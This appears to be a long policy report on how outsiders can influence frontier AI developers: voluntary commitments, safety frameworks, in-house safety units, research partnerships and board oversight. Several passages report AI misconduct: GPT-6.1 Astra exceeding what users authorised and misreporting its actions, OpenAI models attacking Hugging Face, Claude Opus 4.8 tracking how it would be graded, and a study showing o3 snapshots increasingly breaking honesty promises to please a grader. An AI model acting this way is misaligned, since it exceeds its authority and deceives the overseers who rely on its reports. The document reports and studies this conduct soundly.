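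Some indicators are easier to meet than others. A large company can show that it "advances AI safety research" with a few papers, which it might have published anyway. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. The promise may have influenced early signatories more, but it seems at least as likely that companies already working on safety signed first, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

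Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks commit companies to do. They took their criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

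The best framework scored just 34%, but AI developers have had only a few years to develop their rules, while aviation has had decades. It is fairer to compare developers with their peers. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores don't measure how developers behave. A developer might be more careful than its policy requires, or ignore the policy when a launch is close.

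The Future of Life Institute's grades depend more on judgement. Experts could weight the indicators as they liked, not every expert graded every area, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Small gaps between companies' grades therefore mean little. The written findings are more useful to someone who wants to influence a release. At xAI, for example, reviewers found no procedure linking thresholds to deployment decisions, so a launch could go ahead even if everyone agreed that the model had crossed a threshold.

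### Publishing a policy and changing a release

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had done so. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline, and the Seoul text has no provision for companies that miss it.

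The deadline probably did get other companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their first frameworks in early February 2025, in the days around the opening of the Paris summit, though they could have chosen any other month.

It is much harder to find a release that the Seoul commitments changed. The best evidence that a framework can matter is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company tightened security and made its filters against help with biological weapons stricter because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. The framework changed the safeguards but not the decision to launch. Anthropic had also written the first version eight months before the Seoul summit, so the framework did not originate there. When the company restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, it said its framework had not required the restriction.

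Promises of access have a mixed record too. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had accepted government testing at Bletchley had not yet given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies could delay without renouncing their promise, and because the agreement set no date, it was hard to say when a delay became a breach.

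### How commitments weaken

A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro centred on when the company should have published a safety report, since its Seoul commitments set no deadline. Google released the model in late March without a report and described the launch as experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

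Both sides had reasonable arguments. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they assess risk, and a report published after the public has the model comes too late for anyone who wanted to object to the launch. But the text sets no deadline for a report on a particular model and has no rule on whether an experimental release counts. The letter brought the company some bad press five months after the launch, when the model was already in wide use.

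OpenAI's April 2025 framework weakened the company's promise by letting it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can check only the announcement. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and an outsider has little chance of proving it wrong.

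Anthropic's February 2026 revision was the most surprising, because the company had been the first to publish such a policy. Version 3.0 replaced the original promise to pause with a promise to *consider* pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

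That argument has some merit, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold, which contains no exception for competition. The company's best defence is the clause that lets approaches evolve. In Anthropic's favour, the same framework provides for outside review of the company's risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged the framework the most detailed of all. METR keeps a dated list of the versions, so anyone can compare the wording. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

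The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### An illustrative example with two developers

An example shows why a developer might break a promise it made sincerely. Two developers, A and B, have each promised to delay a powerful model until they have better safeguards. The numbers are invented and stand for everything the companies care about, including money, reputation and safety. In each cell, A's result comes first.

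| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in both cases, and the same is true of B. So both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

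If a developer faces a penalty when someone catches it breaking the promise, its expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Breaking the promise gains a developer 1 if its rival delays (4 instead of 3) and 2 if its rival releases (2 instead of 0). The expected penalty must therefore exceed 2 for delay to be the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 4, the chance of detection must be more than one half.

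If the expected cost is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by copying the other, so both will delay if they trust each other and release if they don't. In that range, credible evidence that a rival is delaying could do as much good as a bigger fine. Below 1, releasing is always the better choice for each developer, so trust doesn't help.

To detect a broken commitment, someone has to establish that the model had crossed a threshold before its launch, or that the company had skipped a test it promised to run. This is harder than noticing the launch itself, and without outside testers the chance of detection may be close to zero.

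Penalties are small as well. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. According to a headline in NDTV Profit, OpenAI was nearing $70 billion in annualized revenue in autumn 2026, and at that rate it would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. Losing customers and staff may cost a company more than the fine, but nobody can reliably estimate those losses in advance.

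In this example, OpenAI's condition about rivals also looks better than its critics allow. Suppose B promises to delay only as long as A does, and can launch within weeks. If A launches first, it gets 4 only briefly before both fall to 2, whereas waiting would have kept it at 3. A conditional promise can therefore deter a rival in a way that an unconditional one can't. But this requires each company to see what the other is doing and to agree on what counts as a breach, and OpenAI's clause provides for neither. The clause also does nothing about developers that never promised to wait. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, is not on METR's list of Seoul signatories.

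### Wording a promise that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. In practice, following this advice mostly means replacing a few familiar phrases.

| Part of the promise | Hard to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "If a model poses severe risk" | If the model, tested without safeguards, passes a named test at a stated score |
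| Action | "We may consider a pause" | We will not give the model to customers, or to staff outside the testing team |
| Report | "We will be transparent about safety" | We will publish the test results no later than the day anyone outside gets access, including in a preview or experiment |
| Outside view | "We will work with experts" | A named evaluator will get the model for at least four weeks and may publish its conclusions without our approval |
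| Changes | "Our approach may evolve" | We will publish any change, with reasons, 90 days before it takes effect, and it will not apply to models already in training |

If the Seoul text had included the third row, the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been settled quickly. Under the last row, a company could still abandon a promise, but not in the week of a launch, and staff, customers and officials would have three months to object.

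Whoever drafts the promise should also ask each company to describe its current practice on the day it signs, and again six months later. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the promise changed anything or described what the company was already doing. If the promise covers training as well as release, the company can tell its government when a large training run will start and end, how much computing power it will use and which thresholds the model might approach. This sensitive information may have to stay confidential, but it lets officials notice if a model appears that nobody told them about.

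A company's promise has to be public, because outsiders can't accuse the company of breaking terms they haven't seen. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the White House met leading developers in August 2026 to clarify how it would handle frontier models but kept the rules private.

A penalty is the hardest part of a commitment to obtain. A company could agree to pay a fixed sum into a fund if the evaluator finds a breach, or to withdraw a hosted model until the company has run the missing test. Officials may still find it worthwhile to sign up a company that refuses any penalty, but they should expect its promise to last only until it becomes burdensome to keep.

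### The developers' own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that the three companies had taken up the idea. By late September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They tentatively called the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

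Its planned tasks address real gaps. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. A shared interpretation of the Seoul commitments would make it much harder for each company to read them in its own favour. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave that to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, which some members thought lacked the resources.

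As planned in the autumn, though, SAFA isn't a promise that can be checked and enforced. The plan doesn't include enforcement powers, as Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Good auditors could make detection nearly certain, but without a penalty a developer would still have no reason to wait. Coverage is also a problem, because the planners didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

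SAFA is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would have the industry funding and expertise but not the mandatory membership, penalties or federal supervision, so a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

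The advisers' independence is also uncertain. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject very well, but outsiders would reasonably want to know who can dismiss an adviser whose findings delay a founding company's launch. Smaller companies worry about competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Standards that only the richest developers can afford to meet would keep out competitors whether or not the standards improved safety.

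The companies that signed the White House accord had to hire auditors by the end of December, but SAFA, which is supposed to certify auditors, might not exist until 2027. The first auditors will therefore start work without SAFA's standards, and the companies will have chosen them.

The founders could make SAFA somewhat enforceable without waiting for Congress by signing a contract that sets fixed payments for breaking it. But an agreement between rivals to delay products may violate competition law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow exemption in September, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the White House accord, so the developers will have to persuade him before they can safely agree to delay products. The alternative is a law. *The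 strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models regardless of what the developers had agreed.

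## Research units inside the developer

When a company promises to test its models, its own staff have to do most of the testing. Large developers employ researchers for this in units with names such as safety, alignment, preparedness, responsible AI or societal impact. These researchers seldom make the final decision about a launch, but outsiders can often influence a model through them long before it is released.

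If a suicide-prevention charity finds that chatbots handle long conversations with distressed teenagers badly, it could go to the press after the next launch or take its evidence to the developer's safety unit. Researchers there can turn the evidence into a test, run the test on a snapshot of a model still in training, and show the failure rate to the people planning the launch. They can also write better training examples and rerun the test to see whether the examples helped. The charity can't do any of this itself because it has no access to the model.

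### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four sizes. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger sizes to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. In the meantime, its staff and outside partners studied the model. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, tested how credible readers found its text. OpenAI released the second size in May and the largest by November.

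By then OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse, and it cited what it had learned from its partners as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. The outside research therefore probably helped end the delay rather than cause it. The limited evidence of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, since OpenAI would have found the same if the model were harmless.

Researchers argued about the decision for years, but developers adopted staged release. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with its image model Stable Diffusion, which it hosted before publishing the parameters. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

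### Ways for outsiders to work with a unit

| Arrangement | What the outsider brings | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint study | Study design, analysis and some credibility | Which models and data the outsider sees |
| Shared data | Incident reports or test questions the unit lacks | Whether to use them |
| Research grant from the developer | Work the unit has no time for | The subject, and whether the money continues |
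| Secondment to the unit | Specialist knowledge | What the person may publish |
| Published method | A test or technique the unit can adopt | Whether to run it, and what to do about the result |

A published method is the only one of these that needs no agreement with the developer, and it remains available if the unit's staff leave. It should also include a passing score. Engineers who were offered tools for measuring fairness tended to ask what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

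Grants and secondments are less secure. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very advanced AI, but it disbanded the team behind them five months later. Secondments give outside researchers the closest access to a model, but usually restrict what they can say about it more than other arrangements do.

### What ethics staff report

That exchange about pass marks comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at large technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

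Most of the ethics staff interviewed found their colleagues friendly, but they ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their bosses wanted frequent launches. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when there was little time to collect new data or rethink the design. Interviewees who joined at the design stage had better experiences.

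Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to express their goals that way. One intern's team had to find evidence that not slowing the spread of harmful material would cost the company more than slowing it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Ethics staff also commonly complained about reorganisations, each of which broke some of the personal relationships they depended on. In an extreme case, the same intern had three bosses in three months.

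Some interviewees found ways around these obstacles. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. These tactics can work, but they make the outcome depend on which people are involved. One director, whose company academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because ethical problems rarely came up.

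Such a small sample can't show how common these problems are. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, although those most afraid for their jobs probably refused. The interviews also predate the safety frameworks in which developers at least state in advance which findings should matter. But an earlier survey that Ali and colleagues cite also suggests that companies often ignore findings, since 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored, so it doesn't mean that companies ignore most recommendations.

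### Superalignment and its share of computing

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people who said the team never got close to that amount. Executives set the team's budget each quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, or 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

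Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. By the fourth year, it would have 800 units. The share of a team given 20 units each year would fall from 20% to 2.5%, while the share of a team given 5 units each year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. OpenAI could have defended either allocation as keeping its promise.

The team also lost Sutskever, its most powerful supporter. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Most thought the chip shortage got worse after he was gone, though one said it had existed from the start.

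The team still published a study on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining 25 or so members elsewhere. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development. OpenAI later maintained that it was keeping the 20% commitment, but said it covered safety work across the whole company.

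An outsider who wants a company to fund a research unit should ask for a set amount of computing power each quarter, and for someone outside the product teams to check that the unit receives it.

### Google and the right to publish

A unit can influence people outside the company only if the company lets it publish its findings. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with several academics and colleagues about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, argued that the paper left out relevant research and had reached the company's reviewers a day before the deadline.

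Gebru set out conditions for staying. Google refused them and treated her message as a resignation, but she maintains that it fired her. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI work under a new executive, Marian Croak. It also fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, partly because of the dispute.

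Google failed to suppress the paper, but its Ethical AI team lost both leaders within three months. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed brought up Gebru, a Black woman, as an example of the risks staff from marginalised groups take when they speak up.

Companies can also discourage publication without forbidding it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about risk and that communications staff influenced what the company published. Such discouragement is hard to check from outside because there is no record of the papers that researchers never wrote.

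### The units in 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since the Superalignment team. It created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted the reorganisation as the second such merger in less than two years.

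Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the merger would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This could be a real improvement, because late involvement was one of the ethics staff's main complaints. But the executive who hears a warning is also responsible for the research it might slow down. Chen also wrote, in a memo obtained by WIRED, that OpenAI was training models faster and that release cycles had shortened greatly, which leaves less time to act on a warning.

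The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, in both accounts, separate leaders now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said they all report to Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor. So the dispute is partly about whether to call this arrangement a team. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that by mid-August OpenAI's head of ethics and its chief futurist, who had led the mission alignment team, had also left.

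Even in this state, the unit ran tests that affected two launches in September. OpenAI first slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The model came out on September 3, at first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company strengthened its protections because of the finding.

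OpenAI halted the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of the White House accord. It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond what users had authorised and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Because the plan, the change and the stated reason are all public, this is the best recent evidence that in-house research can stop a launch.

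Outside pressure may have helped. OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and days before the decision OpenAI had announced a much broader review of its models' actions during training and testing, as TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* notes. Another embarrassment would have hurt the company. But outside critics couldn't have known that this model misreported its actions. It is also unclear whether the merger helped, since the same researchers might have found the same problems under the old structure. Not everyone on the staff was satisfied. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October and called the company's culture broken.

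Journalists have followed such units less closely at the other main developers. Anthropic's researchers found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 during training that the model was tracking how it would be graded, even when it did not write about grading. Google DeepMind has a safety and alignment team. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most members to work on generative AI.

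### A joint study of unfinished models

In July 2026 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study that outsiders couldn't have done alone. It was about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model might learn to do whatever the grader rewards rather than what its developer wants. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell which of the two the model has learned by watching it.

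Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made the two disagree. They used snapshots that OpenAI had saved while training its o3 model. One of their tests worked like this:

1. They made two copies of a snapshot.
2. They trained the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences.
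3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised to be honest and had to break the promise to finish.
4. They compared how often each copy broke it.

The second copy's documents describe leaders who care most about finishing, so it should break the promise more often than the first copy if the model follows its developer. It should break the promise less often than the first if the model follows the grader. With a snapshot from early in training, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap in the grader's favour grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model had become much more responsive to the grader during training.

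The documents had to describe both preferences because, in preliminary experiments with documents that described only one, models seemed to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

The snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that customers used. The tests covered only coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that some unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured the grader. Still, an outsider with only the finished model could not have seen the trend across training. Newer models can also recognise such a test and adjust their behaviour, which makes access to their training more valuable.

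The study came too late to affect o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It could still change how OpenAI trains later models, though the company hasn't said it has. OpenAI deserves credit because its staff put their names to an unflattering result about its own model.

### Meta and the 2020 election

The best-documented joint study concerns social media. In 2020 Meta agreed to let 17 outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Two of them, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the others. The founders of an organization that arranges such partnerships had recommended the two to Meta. The academics secured the right to publish whatever they found, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

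They also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model for others. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained where Meta had kept control:

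- The academics designed the studies and had the last word on the analysis, but Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds. It also didn't let them invent new features to test.
- Meta's researchers held the raw data. The academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen.
- The academics had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that a different kind of network data had been available.
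- Meta recommended starting with the experiments, which its researchers expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so Wagner couldn't tell whether the company was protecting its image.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, hiding reshared posts didn't reduce polarisation and left users knowing less about politics. Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented the results as further evidence that its platforms alone have little harmful effect. Wagner thought some of this went beyond the findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

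Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed that the academics used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. There was no partnership for the 2024 election, and Meta made its platforms harder for academics to study, according to Tech Policy Press.

One of the academics' own safeguards also limited their influence. Meta's executives weren't supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, so that they couldn't interfere with the research. Wagner thought this delay made major changes before the 2024 election less likely. Researchers who want to change a product could instead agree in writing on their methods and their right to publish, then share early results with the people who can act on them.

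### Reputation and access

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company exaggerates its interest in ethics to look responsible. OpenAI, for example, got favourable publicity for a computing budget that, according to team insiders, it never delivered. Wagner thought Meta's researchers wanted outside partners mainly because their own findings lacked credibility. A respected unit can also make a risky launch look safer than it is.

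The usual defense of in-house research units is that they have access nobody else has. The GPT-6.1 Astra and o3 findings show that this is mostly true, but developers decide who gets access and could give outsiders more. A better defense is that a company can want a good reputation and still fix real problems. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff got some changes made, though inconsistently. Wanting a good reputation also gives a company reason to listen to these staff, because it will be embarrassed if the leaders of a unit it has boasted about resign in public.

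An internal research unit is most useful to an outsider when the problem is easy to fix or the company has already said which result would stop a launch. It is a poor choice for someone who thinks the company shouldn't build the model at all, because the unit's staff depend on the company for their jobs, chips and access.

### Signs of a unit without influence

No single sign is conclusive. OpenAI's safety staff had just lost several leaders when their tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But a unit that shows several of these signs is probably not worth an outsider's time:

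- It first sees a model after the company has set the launch date.
- Nobody can name a launch that it delayed or a feature that it changed.
- Its computing budget is a percentage that nobody has defined, and the executives who refuse its requests need the same chips for products.
- It publishes on AI in general but hardly ever on the company's own models.
- Product teams don't have to answer its findings in writing, so ignoring one costs them nothing.
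- Its managers change every few months, and nobody takes over the unresolved findings.
- The company judges its staff by the same launch and revenue targets as the product teams.

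## Internal review and outside members of boards and committees

Researchers who find a problem in a model rarely decide how the company responds. They report to a review group, which makes a recommendation to executives, and in some companies a committee of the board can overrule those executives. Outsiders can join this process as directors, committee members or advisers. Some committee seats put them very close to a release decision, but companies have also withheld information from such bodies or closed them when they became inconvenient.

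### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A review under it goes roughly like this:

1. Staff run automatic tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, challenges the report. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial by outsiders.
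3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that would remain.
4. The group recommends a release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stricter conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
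6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The advisory group is a second team but is not independent, because its members work for the executives who can reject their advice. Under the framework, they are supposed to keep their requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group may invite independent outside experts to give an opinion. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so people beyond the few directly involved could criticize a weak case.

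This procedure covers only severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that made a few hundred teenagers more depressed would fall far below that threshold, so people concerned about such harm would need to turn to a different body.

GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities tested the procedure in August 2026. If a model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When early tests couldn't rule out that Astra had reached it, the company paused only activities that didn't meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). About a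 week later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt didn't yet apply, because the finding was preliminary. But its reviewers had no written standard for the safeguards when they had to judge the most dangerous model the company had built.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the test results mean for the company's risk assessment. The written case is now called a Risk Report, and it covers both the total risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. GovAI explains that if the company goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. An extra check is sensible here because a company in a race will always be tempted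 to argue that its rivals are doing it anyway.

Google DeepMind (2025) promised that a model that reached a dangerous capability level would go on general release only if a corporate governance body approved its *safety case*, a written argument that the developer has reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Later that year, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. A Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a separate council on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) brings together senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, according to Google (2026). Executives also chair the internal council that reviews research projects and collaborations, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

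The three developers differ most in their oversight above the executive level. Any company's board can overrule its managers, so the last column lists only special arrangements.

| Developer | Who examines the case | Who decides | Special check from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialists and colleagues who comment on their findings | Responsible Scaling Officer on the risk assessment; the public record rarely shows who approves the launch | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies on marginal risk |
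| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt any release on safety or security grounds |
| Google DeepMind | Reviewers of the safety case | Launch Review forum | Alphabet directors sit on the AGI council alongside managers |

On paper, OpenAI gives outsiders the most power and Google gives them the least. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 policy, calls the policy's new governance section thin and finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

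### Four ways in

| Way in | What the outsider may see | What the outsider may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on a board or its committee | Board papers, plus whatever else the member asks for and gets | Whether to stop a release, if the committee has that power |
| Conditions set by a regulator | Whatever the company has agreed to report | Who inside the company can stop a release, but usually not the fate of a particular model |
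| Expert council | The plans that product teams choose to share | Nothing |
| Investor's right of approval | Whatever the contract provides, which may include the unreleased model | Whether a release covered by the contract goes ahead |

An expert council is the easiest of these to join because it burdens the company the least. Joining the other three takes leverage, such as money the company wants, a legal power, or a reputation good enough that the company will accept some inconvenience to benefit from it.

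### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2024 it planned a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both supervise charities and could have gone to court. The timing also helped them, because investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

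Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts. A year after the review began, both offices agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety:

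- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.
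- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of shareholders.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

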